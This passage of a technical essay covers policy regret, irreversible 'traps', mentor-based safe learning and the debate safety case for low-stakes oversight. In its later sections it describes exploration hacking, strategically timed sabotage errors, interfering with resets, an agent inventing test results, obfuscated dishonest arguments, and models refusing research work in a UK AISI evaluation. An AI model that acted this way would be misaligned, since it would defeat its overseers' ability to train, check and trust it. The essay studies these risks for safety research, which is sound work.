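Suppose the learner in the example has deployed only θ = 1, z has no noise, and θ lies between 0 and 2. On the data from θ = 1, the model θ = 2 would have a loss of −0.5. The shift in the data can change this by at most L_zε = 0.5, so the performative risk of θ = 2 lies between −1 and 0. A bandit algorithm that used only the loss of −0.75 at θ = 1 and a bound on how steeply the risk can change could place the risk of θ = 2 only between −2.75 and 1.25. Jagadeesan and colleagues use the narrower intervals to discard models that cannot be optimal,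 often without deploying any model near them.

Their regret bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_zε)^(d/(d+2))

Here d, the zooming dimension, measures how many models are nearly optimal, and is at most the number of parameters. The bound for the bandit approach has L_θ + L_zε in place of L_zε, where L_θ is how steeply the loss can change with θ on fixed data. With d = 2, a million rounds, L_θ = 1 and L_zε = 0.01, the performative bound is about 4,200 and the bandit bound about 32,000. The performative bound is smaller because the data react only weakly to the model. If they don't react at all, only its √T term remains, whereas the bandit algorithm must still explore. For models with many parameters, d can be large, and the second term then approaches L_zεT, which is linear in T, like the εT term for weak reactions.

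Jagadeesan and colleagues obtain regret of order √T if θ shifts the data by an unknown linear amount, even when the performative risk is not convex. The example satisfies this condition if θ changes only the mean of z. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are then enough to measure the feedback. Retraining from 0 changes θ by 1 and then by 0.25. The ratio of the second change to the first, 0.25, is the feedback coefficient, from which the operator can calculate both the stable point, 4/3, and the optimum, 2. But if the mean of z also rose by 0.1 between the two rounds for an unrelated reason, the operator would estimate a coefficient of 0.35 and calculate an optimum of 3.3, when the true optimum is 2.2.

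### Populations that respond slowly

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the new data depend on both the deployed model and the current state of the population, and some groups adjust faster than others. Brown and colleagues give conditions under which retraining still converges to an equilibrium near an optimal classifier, whether the operator retrains after every round or less often.

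The better model is harder to recognise when the data react slowly. Suppose that in each round the mean of z moves only a tenth of the way towards 1 + 0.25θ, and that an operator that has long deployed θ = 4/3 switches to θ = 2. In the first round the mean rises from 1.333 to 1.35, and the loss is −0.70, up from −0.889 before the switch. The new model does worse in each of the first ten rounds, so an operator that ran a ten-round trial would reject it, even though it is optimal. It takes 26 rounds to make up the accumulated difference.

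*Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) studies data that depend on every model deployed so far, with each model's influence fading geometrically. Competing with the best fixed model is then equivalent to minimising policy regret, which includes the loss while the population adjusts. Farina and Perdomo's stability theorem also extends to data that depend on the whole history, but like external regret, it takes that history as given.

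### AI-generated text in later training data

Language models change later training data by adding text to the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They combined two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

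How much model output a new model is trained on depends on which pages its developer uses. The share of pages counted as containing model output was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites. Visokay and colleagues count pages, not words, so a page on which a person used a model to correct a few sentences may count as much as one a model wrote entirely. They also combine the output of all models, so the figures don't show how far any one model affects its own successor.

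Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text. As a rough illustration, suppose that 24% of the training text comes from the previous model, that each model reproduces the habits in its training text, and that models don't affect the human-written text. A quirk in the original model then has 24% of its initial strength in the next model, 6% in the one after and about 1% in the third. If the generated share were 90%, the quirk would take 22 generations to fall below a tenth of its initial strength. In reality, people pick up phrases from models, so the human-written text changes too.

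Developers also create such loops deliberately. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes self-evolving systems in which the current language model generates and selects the data for its own further training. It is hard to find comparable measurements of how deployed models change the ratings and tests that developers use to judge later models, although such changes would alter the loss itself.

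### Steering people towards predictable behaviour

A model can reduce its performative risk by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the prediction changes the bias of a coin. We can apply this example to the bank. Suppose its applicants fall into two equal groups. If the bank predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. Raising a group's predicted risk by 10 percentage points raises its default rate by 2 percentage points, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The bank scores its model by squared error.

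| Model | Predicted risk | Actual default rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is accurate about both groups. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between them, because more extreme predictions push the groups further apart and make each applicant's outcome easier to predict. The stable model therefore has policy regret of about 0.004 per applicant, but no external regret. The loss does not include the harm of the extra defaults in the high-risk group.

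Accurate predictions do not rule out a bad outcome either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that when predictions influence outcomes but not the features they are based on, a learner can always efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. He also shows that such predictions can have the highest performative risk of any in the comparison class. For example, if every prediction fulfils itself exactly, people with a predicted risk p default with probability p. Predicting 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, but its squared error of 0.25 is the worst possible. Predicting 0% for everyone and predicting 100% for everyone both have zero error, so the bank's loss is the same whether nobody defaults or everybody does.

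Data from existing users may not reveal the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

Perdomo points out that the designer could instead choose a loss that rewards the outcome itself, such as repayment. Even a small difference between losses can matter. In the example with 4/3 and 2, the loss −zθ + θ²/2 differs from half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2, only by z²/2, which does not depend on θ. The two losses therefore select the same model on any fixed dataset, and retraining with either converges to 4/3. Under squared error, 4/3 is also optimal, but under the original loss the optimum is 2, because that loss rewards the model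 for raising z.

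## Irreversible actions and the need for recovery

An operator who searches for the best model by deploying several must be able to withdraw the bad ones, but withdrawing a model doesn't help if it has already done permanent damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. The damage per round can be small. In the version of the patch example where each patch adds 0.001 to every later loss, a single patch puts the operator in a trap.

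### Why trial and error fails

Suppose a coding agent finds an old archive in a company's storage, and in each round it can keep or delete the archive. While the archive exists, it slows the agent's work, and the loss is 0.3 per round. If the archive is a duplicate, deleting it permanently lowers the loss to 0.2 per round. If it is the only copy of the customer records, deleting it permanently raises the loss to 1 per round. The agent cannot tell which is the case before it deletes the archive.

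Let D_t be the probability that the agent has deleted the archive by round t. Before the deletion both cases look the same, so D_t is the same in both. The expected policy regret is then:

Duplicate: Σ 0.1(1 − D_t)

Only copy: Σ 0.7D_t

Adding the second sum to seven times the first always gives 0.7T, so at least one of the two regrets must be 0.0875T or more, which is 87.5 over 1,000 rounds. Deleting at once risks a regret of 700, and never deleting risks 100.

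A learner can fall into a trap like this one in any round, whereas the adversary that bases every loss on the first action can trap it only in the first. Kosoy points out that standard algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of deleting the archive in each round, the archive has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

### Low external regret after the damage

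Suppose the agent deletes the only copy in round 1. Its total loss over 1,000 rounds is 1,000 and its policy regret is 700, but its external regret is only 0.7. As with the first-action adversary, both actions have the same loss in every later round, so only round 1 contributes to external regret.

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives a similar example with two experts, comparators that recommend an action in each round. Once the learner changes its initial action, both experts lose 1 in every later round.

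Many regret bounds in reinforcement learning do not capture the lasting harm of irreversible actions. Their proofs divide time into episodes, and Kosoy distinguishes two ways of doing so. Some proofs reset the environment after each episode, which removes traps. Others do not reset it, and compare the learner in each episode with a policy that acts optimally from the learner's current state. A learner that enters a trap in one episode can then have no regret in later ones, because the comparison policy also starts those episodes in the trap.

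### Assumptions that rule out traps

Guarantees of low policy regret usually assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. The table gives five versions of this assumption.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bounded memory | The loss depends only on the current action and the m before it |
| Communicating states | From any state, some policy reaches every other state |
| Value stability | After any k rounds, some policy can catch up with the best one, except for a shortfall that grows more slowly than k |
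| Recoverability | After any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average |
| Repeatable value | Following a comparator for long enough reveals its value, whenever the learner starts |

Value stability and recoverability come from Ryabko and Hutter (2008), *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. The last assumption comes from de Farias and Megiddo (2006), *Combining expert advice in reactive environments*. Their earlier conference paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, explains that reactive environments call for a subtler definition of an expert's value and more careful exploration.

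The first four assumptions run from strongest to weakest, at least when losses follow a fixed rule and there are finitely many states. Bounded memory implies communicating states, because the state is the list of the last m actions and the learner can produce any such list in m rounds. Ryabko and Hutter prove that communicating states imply value stability, which implies recoverability.

None of these implications holds in reverse:

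- **Communicating states without bounded memory.** Suppose the agent can toggle a software setting or leave it alone, and the loss is 0 if the setting is right and 1 if it is wrong. One toggle corrects any mistake, but the current setting depends on every toggle since the first round.
- **Value stability without communicating states.** A team may be unable to reverse its choice of programming language, but if both languages serve equally well, the choice does no lasting harm.
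- **Recoverability without value stability.** Imagine a row of slot machines in which only the first pays out, and a player who can move one machine per round. After k moves away from the first machine, the player needs k moves to get back.

Repeatable value and recoverability do not imply each other. In the toggle example the learner can always recover, but "leave it alone" has no single value because it loses 0 or 1 per round depending on the initial setting. Conversely, suppose that repeating either of two actions always loses 0.5 per round, while alternating between them loses nothing. If the learner ever takes the same action ten times in a row, alternating also loses 0.5 per round from then on. The learner can measure the value of each constant action at any time, but if it repeats the action ten times in a row to do so, it permanently loses the better policy.

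The speed of recovery affects what a learner can achieve. For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct one policy that reaches the best long-run average in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, their policy comes close to the best average infinitely often but may fall far below it in between.

They show with an example that slow recovery can make the stronger result impossible. Action a always earns 1. Action b earns nothing unless there is a hidden bonus. If there is, b earns 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken a in total. To test for the bonus, the agent must therefore have spent more than half of all its rounds on b. If there is no bonus, its average is then below 1/2, when always taking a would have given an average of 1. The bonus may also require some unknown minimum number of earlier a's, so the agent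 has to keep repeating the test.

For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter lower the benchmark to the best average that remains attainable after any finite history, however bad. If the archive is the only copy, that benchmark is a loss of 1 per round, which every policy meets.

### Asking a mentor

The agent could avoid the trap if it could ask someone about the archive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives an input each round and either acts or queries a mentor. When the agent queries, it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it.

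The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and Plaut and colleagues require the total to approach zero as T grows. A low average risk per round would not be enough, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened.

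Access to a mentor isn't enough alone. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with an independent safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With their similarity constant L, defined below, set to 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000.

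The positive result needs two further assumptions:

1. The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. For some classes this also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated.
2. The mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If the inputs are a distance δ apart, using the wrong one's action adds at most Lδ to the risk.

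The algorithm predicts the mentor's action with a version of Hedge, which it updates on queries made at random. It also queries whenever the current input is far from every earlier random query on which the mentor took the predicted action. Hedge makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk that each mistake adds. Over a million rounds with single-feature inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100,000 queries and about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of at most L/10,000, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01L.

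For n features, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten features, the agent queries the mentor in about 72% of a million rounds. Reducing this to 10% would take about 10^42 rounds.

The mentor only has to know what it would do with the current input. It doesn't have to know the risks, explain its choice, or be optimal. But the agent becomes only about as safe as the mentor.

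### From avoiding catastrophe to policy regret

The 2024 result evaluates the mentor on the inputs that the agent encountered, which has the same flaw as external regret if the agent's actions affect those inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this flaw by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so that the mentor has its own sequence of states. If the agent deletes the only copy of an archive that the mentor would have kept, the agent's regret now grows in every later round.

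The new bound follows from the old kind of guarantee. Because the algorithm never uses payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. One such function is the probability that an action leads to a particular set of states. The agent's chance of being in any set of states therefore stays close to the mentor's. If the total regret in the catastrophe problem, measured as a sum, is at most R, the regret on ordinary rewards is at most (T + 1)R.

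Both this regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that an initial dataset could reduce the number of queries, since their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment.

The similarity assumption is hard to satisfy. Two archives may have nearly the same name, size and date even though one is a duplicate and the other is the only copy. After the mentor deletes the duplicate, the agent may delete the only copy without asking. The theorem applies only if the distance measure places the two archives far apart. The agent must also compute these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem.

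### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that follows Plaut's algorithm learns to match its mentor, while Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor. Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to the advisor, then watch as the advisor acts in its place. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above some ε.

In the archive example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent delegates the decision for up to 44 rounds. If the archive is the only copy, the advisor never deletes it, and the agent has no regret. If it is a duplicate, the advisor has a more than 99% chance of deleting it within those 44 rounds, and the expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 1.8. Without an advisor, no learner can guarantee an expected regret below 87.5.

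Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It periodically picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

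The regret compares the agent with the optimal policy, which under the assumptions contains only actions the advisor might take. The advisor may still be very unlikely to carry out the whole policy. If a task needs 20 correct decisions and the advisor gets each right with probability 0.1, it completes the task about once in 10^20 attempts, while the agent can learn to complete it nearly every time. The guarantee doesn't apply if the best action is one the advisor would never take.

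For an effective horizon of H rounds, set by how heavily the agent discounts the future, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is typically of order H^(1/4). At H = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and mild penalties for recoverable errors, the regret bound is uninformative until H exceeds about 55 million, even if an unspecified constant in the theorem is only 1.

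### When the supervisor is wrong, slow or influenced

Supervisors make mistakes, and both approaches pass them on to the agent. If a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it will almost certainly cause one within a million rounds, and so will an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. Kosoy's assumption is stricter, because if the advisor takes even one unsafe action, the agent may conclude that the action is safe and repeat it.

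A supervisor may also answer too late. In these models the answer arrives before the agent has to act, which is realistic for deleting an archive but less so for a car approaching an obstacle. The agent could wait if waiting is safe, but a car that stops in a motorway lane to wait for help may enter a trap by doing so.

The agent may also influence its supervisor. After approving 1,000 harmless deletions, a mentor may approve the next one without looking, but the theorems assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. One could preserve this assumption by treating the mentor's attentiveness as part of the state, but the benchmark would then include the mentor's inattentive behaviour. Kosoy's agent needs fewer answers, so it has fewer chances to wear down or mislead the advisor, but a single misleading answer could be enough to cause an irreversible mistake.

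### Limiting the rate of harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee that does not assume a reliable supervisor. An agent proposes several actions, always including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score each action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score and λ sets the level of caution. After observing the loss ℓ_t, it updates λ:

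λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the average loss that the operator is willing to accept, and η is the step size. Suppose that above some level λ_safe the system always takes the baseline, whose loss never exceeds α. Then λ cannot rise more than η above the larger of λ_safe and its starting value. If it starts at λ_1, below λ_safe, adding up the updates gives

total loss ≤ αT + (λ_safe − λ_1)/η + 1

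With α = 0.05, λ_safe = 5, λ_1 = 0 and η = 1, the total loss over 1,000 rounds is at most 56. The bound holds for any sequence of states, including one that depends on the agent's actions. It limits the loss that actually occurs, so it doesn't require a comparator or a hypothetical history.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made adversarial. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that records unethical choices. In both, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

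That match is a reason not to rely on the method where harm is irreversible. Each round without a loss lowers λ by ηα, so caution keeps falling until the system does something harmful. This may be an acceptable way to find the right level when the stakes are low. But if one of the 56 permitted losses comes from deleting the only archive, the baseline action loses 1 in every round from then on, and the assumption behind the guarantee no longer holds. If the operator instead records a loss only in the round when the archive is deleted, the bound still holds, but the permanent loss of the records is counted as a single bad round.

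## The low-stakes argument for online training

If a few bad decisions can't do much harm, an operator may not need a mentor to prevent mistakes, because it can let the system make them and then retrain it to avoid them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

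In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to anticipate which new inputs a deployed model will receive. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while, the operator retrains it on the new cases, and the mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The remaining problem is to find a training objective that rewards what people want. Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate that problem, and he did not claim the assumption holds for AI in general.

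### Adding up single decisions

The argument scores each output by everything that follows from it. An aligned system is one that does what its overseers want. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y in round t and is aligned in every later round. Let ρ be the largest difference in U_t that a single output can make. Let k be the retraining delay, which means that the operator can train on all data up to round t before the decision in round t + k. The target is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

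ρk√T

As Buhl and colleagues explain, the setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If each decision is worth about ρ, the total value is ρT, and the relative gap is k/√T. With k = 100, this gap is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after a hundred million, ignoring constants.

The proof compares the system's output y_t with y*_t, the output of an aligned system in the same position. By definition, U_t(y_t) already assumes aligned behaviour from round t + 1 onwards, so on average it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When we add up the shortfalls for all rounds, everything except the first and last terms cancels:

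Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)] = U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T)

The first term on the right is the utility of a run that is aligned from the start, and the second is the utility of the run that took place. Christiano wrote this regret as actual minus aligned utility, which would give a worse system a lower regret. The identity is the performance difference lemma with the aligned policy as the reference.

The right-hand side is policy regret, because the aligned run has its own history. But each term on the left compares two outputs on the history the learner produced. The two sides can be equal because U_t counts all of an output's later effects in the round when the system chooses that output. An algorithm with low external regret on U therefore has low policy regret on the outcomes.

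### The patch example with two kinds of score

In the patch example, the aligned policy is to fix every time, and utility is the total loss with its sign reversed. The choice in one round affects only that round and the next, so the two scores are:

| Code now | Choice | Loss this round | Loss over two rounds if the agent fixes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fix | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clean | Patch | 0.2 | 1.0 |
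| Messy | Fix | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Messy | Patch | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A patch is 0.1 better than a fix on immediate losses, so plain Hedge mostly patches. With U, a patch is 0.4 worse, as in the long-run values that MDP-E used, and Hedge's policy regret over 1,000 rounds falls from 328 to about 19. The sum also gives the right total for an agent that always patches. Its first 999 patches are each 0.4 worse than a fix and the last is 0.1 better, so the total is 399.5, which matches the policy regret found earlier.

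A retraining delay of 100 rounds roughly doubles Hedge's regret on U, to about 39. The agent makes its first 100 choices without any feedback, and about 50 of them are patches.

When losses are convex, the operator can do better than Christiano's target by treating everything between two retrainings as one large round with a loss of up to ρk. There are T/k such rounds, so the regret is of order ρk√(T/k), or ρ√(kT). For a service that makes 10,000 decisions a day and retrains daily, k/√T takes a million days to fall to 10%, whereas √(k/T) takes 100 days.

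### Supplying U

The overseer has to know roughly how each output affects the future. Suppose a reviewer believes that a patch adds 0.05 to the next loss, when it really adds 0.5. The reviewer would then score a patch as 0.05 better than a fix, and training would produce an agent that patches nearly every time. Any estimate above 0.1 would lead to the right behaviour. In general, if the scores are wrong by at most δ, the true regret over T rounds can exceed the measured regret by up to 2δT, or 2δ per round, however long the system runs.

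Christiano accepts that nobody can compute U, since some consequences become known only years later. He therefore weakens the goal, requiring the system to do as well as an aligned one in the overseer's expectation but not in every possible course of events. A reviewer who expects patches to add only 0.05 would judge that an agent that always patches meets this goal.

Retraining also means the model no longer has to generalise correctly to new kinds of input, because it receives feedback on them. But the overseer then has to judge every new kind of case correctly, including cases that nobody foresaw when choosing the objective.

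### Losses that are not convex

The √T in Christiano's target assumes convex losses. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the proofs of efficient convergence usually don't apply to current models (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*).

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent runs its tests with probability p and, independently, reads the test results with probability q. The loss is 0.5 if it does neither, 0.55 if it does only one, which wastes effort, and 0.1 if it does both. The expected loss is

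0.5 + 0.05p + 0.05q − 0.5pq

If p and q both start below 0.1, gradient descent lowers both until the agent does neither. Its loss then stays 0.4 per round higher than that of an agent that does both, however long training continues.

Christiano replies that if training cannot find the best model, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike. The relevant comparator is then the best model that training can find. He admits that the argument is heuristic and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it. The example suggests that the reply would fail if small steps in training led easily to an agent that invents its test results, but not to one that runs and reads the tests, because the difficulty would then hold back only the honest agent.

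So the argument also needs an aligned model, if one exists, to be about as easy to find as an unaligned one. Christiano says any satisfactory alignment method would have to establish this anyway. There are reasons to doubt that this condition holds. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in its 2025 research agenda that in some debate games honesty can be intractably harder than deception. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a practical amount of time.

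*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives another reason, based on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. It finds that training can select a simpler policy over one with lower regret. If the unaligned policy is simpler, more training data may be needed before training selects the aligned one. The result comes from a theory of Bayesian learning and applies to the usual training of neural networks only by analogy.

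The comparator also changes during training, because the argument compares each version of the model with an aligned system of similar ability, whereas ordinary regret uses one fixed comparator. Christiano suggests comparing the model instead with either the best modification of itself or the most capable aligned model at the end of training. He expects the second option to be somewhat harder.

### How much one decision can cost

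Because U includes all later effects, ρ can be large even when the immediate harm is small. In the archive example, deleting the only copy adds 0.7 to the loss in every later round, so ρ is about 700 over 1,000 rounds. Even without a retraining delay, ρ√T is then about 22,000, but the agent can lose at most 1,000.

Slow damage can have the same effect. In the variant where each patch adds 0.001 to every later loss, one patch adds at most about 0.9 more to the total loss than a fix does over 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the difference can reach about 1,000, and ρ√T is a million, the largest total loss possible. A patch is therefore low-stakes over a short deployment but high-stakes over a long one.

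Christiano's low-stakes condition is demanding. It requires, for example, that no AI system be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources. He adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even with safeguards that slow every large change, conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small steps if people didn't understand what the AI was doing.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the low-stakes setting was useful but doubted that it was an especially clean way to divide the problem. One could instead assume that the system is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano objected that this assumption has no clear meaning when several rewards fit the training data but disagree about a new input. Shah concluded that the main advantage of the low-stakes assumption is that it is about the environment, not the AI.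 He also liked that the reward only has to be good enough on the cases the system is trained on.

Christiano conceded that the separation between environment and AI is imperfect, because U depends partly on the training method. A method that gave the system new ways to do harm would itself raise the stakes.

### The debate safety case sketch

Buhl and colleagues base their safety case sketch on the low-stakes argument. Their proposed research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. The sketch makes four claims about the agent:

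1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher level, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

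Debate supplies the score used in place of U. For each answer or action, the debaters argue over a question such as "is this answer true?" or "is this the right next action?", and a model that simulates human judges decides who won. The developers retrain on these results every k steps. They also train a checker to debate the finished paper n times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would have a 0.1% chance of passing three. Repetition would not help if the paper exploited a consistent weakness in the judge.

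Because debate leaves some errors, Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, each term is 1% of the total value after a hundred million decisions. A longer deployment reduces only the first term.

This bound treats correct answers as harmless, but a correct answer can have bad later effects. A coding agent may accurately report that its patch passes the tests, and the next round's loss is still 0.5 higher. Pfau, a co-author of the sketch, describes a related problem in which a model may steer researchers away from a promising direction over time through answers that each look reasonable. Asking the judge whether an action is the right next one could reveal such effects, but only if the judge can foresee them.

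#### Strategies that the model never tries

Training cannot reinforce a strategy the model never tries. A model could exploit this by avoiding certain successful strategies, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward.

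One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train the other against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent probably had no strong strategies left to discover. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and take the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to obtain robust guarantees, which they call a major gap.

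#### From an error rate to safety

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many errors effective sabotage would take. Suppose a 12-hour run contains 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, so the expected number of errors is 10. If sabotage takes 30 errors and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million.

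However, the model may be able to choose where its errors fall. UK AISI notes that in standard learning theory, failures fall randomly over the data, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls them strategically. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run bad. The developers therefore need a bound on errors that holds within each run.

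Buhl and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in this part. Online training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm. The agent might also interfere with the resets, or mislead people gradually through statements that are technically true. They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be low-stakes. For high-stakes settings, they suggest running debates on candidate actions before the agent acts, which would reduce the harm but not fully solve the problem.

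#### Mistakes by the judge

The sketch assumes that the judge's random errors will average out over training, so that only systematic errors matter. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that a few errors can do much more damage than this assumption allows. They treat debate as an online learning problem in which the debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the correct answers. For any constant d above 1, they find problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes at least on the order of db mistakes if the judge is wrong in b rounds.

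In ordinary online learning with b wrong labels, some algorithm makes about b mistakes plus a term that grows as √b, if the class is simple enough to learn. In debate with d = 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the learner wrong about 20% of the time, ignoring constants. This result covers the worst case, where errors may fall in the most damaging rounds, so it doesn't refute the assumption about random errors. The worst case matters if debaters can learn which questions confuse the judge.

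Lechner and colleagues also find problems that two opposed debaters cannot learn but cooperating debaters can learn with a constant number of mistakes. This weakens the case for the first claim, since debaters may not find an honest winning strategy even if one exists.

### Work since the sketch

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that was published a month later in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. At equilibrium the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error parameter (for ε = 1%, at least 95%). This holds if no small set of evidence decides the outcome and the first AI makes only claims whose truth it can determine. If it cannot break its argument down in this way, its expected reward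 falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell that training has failed. The protocol thus partly addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, but the result assumes that training reaches equilibrium.

UK AISI has also tested for the kind of sabotage that the sketch is meant to prevent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI lab and found no confirmed research sabotage, although two Claude models frequently refused to engage with some of the work. Souly and colleagues note that the range of scenarios and the possibility that models recognise a test limit the evidence. The sketch would also need an error rate for a long deployment, which the study doesn't establish.

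The institute has since spread its support widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) announced the first grants of its Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute. He plans to pursue several approaches to alignment because he doesn't think any one of them is very likely to work.

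### Whether deployments in 2026 are low-stakes

Most individual actions by AI agents seem to have low stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, but an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, may do little harm.

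These averages are weak evidence about ρ, which depends on the most harmful action available. Anthropic also judged each call in isolation, so it could not measure damage that builds up over a sequence of actions. The data cover one provider, and Claude itself made the classifications. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot.

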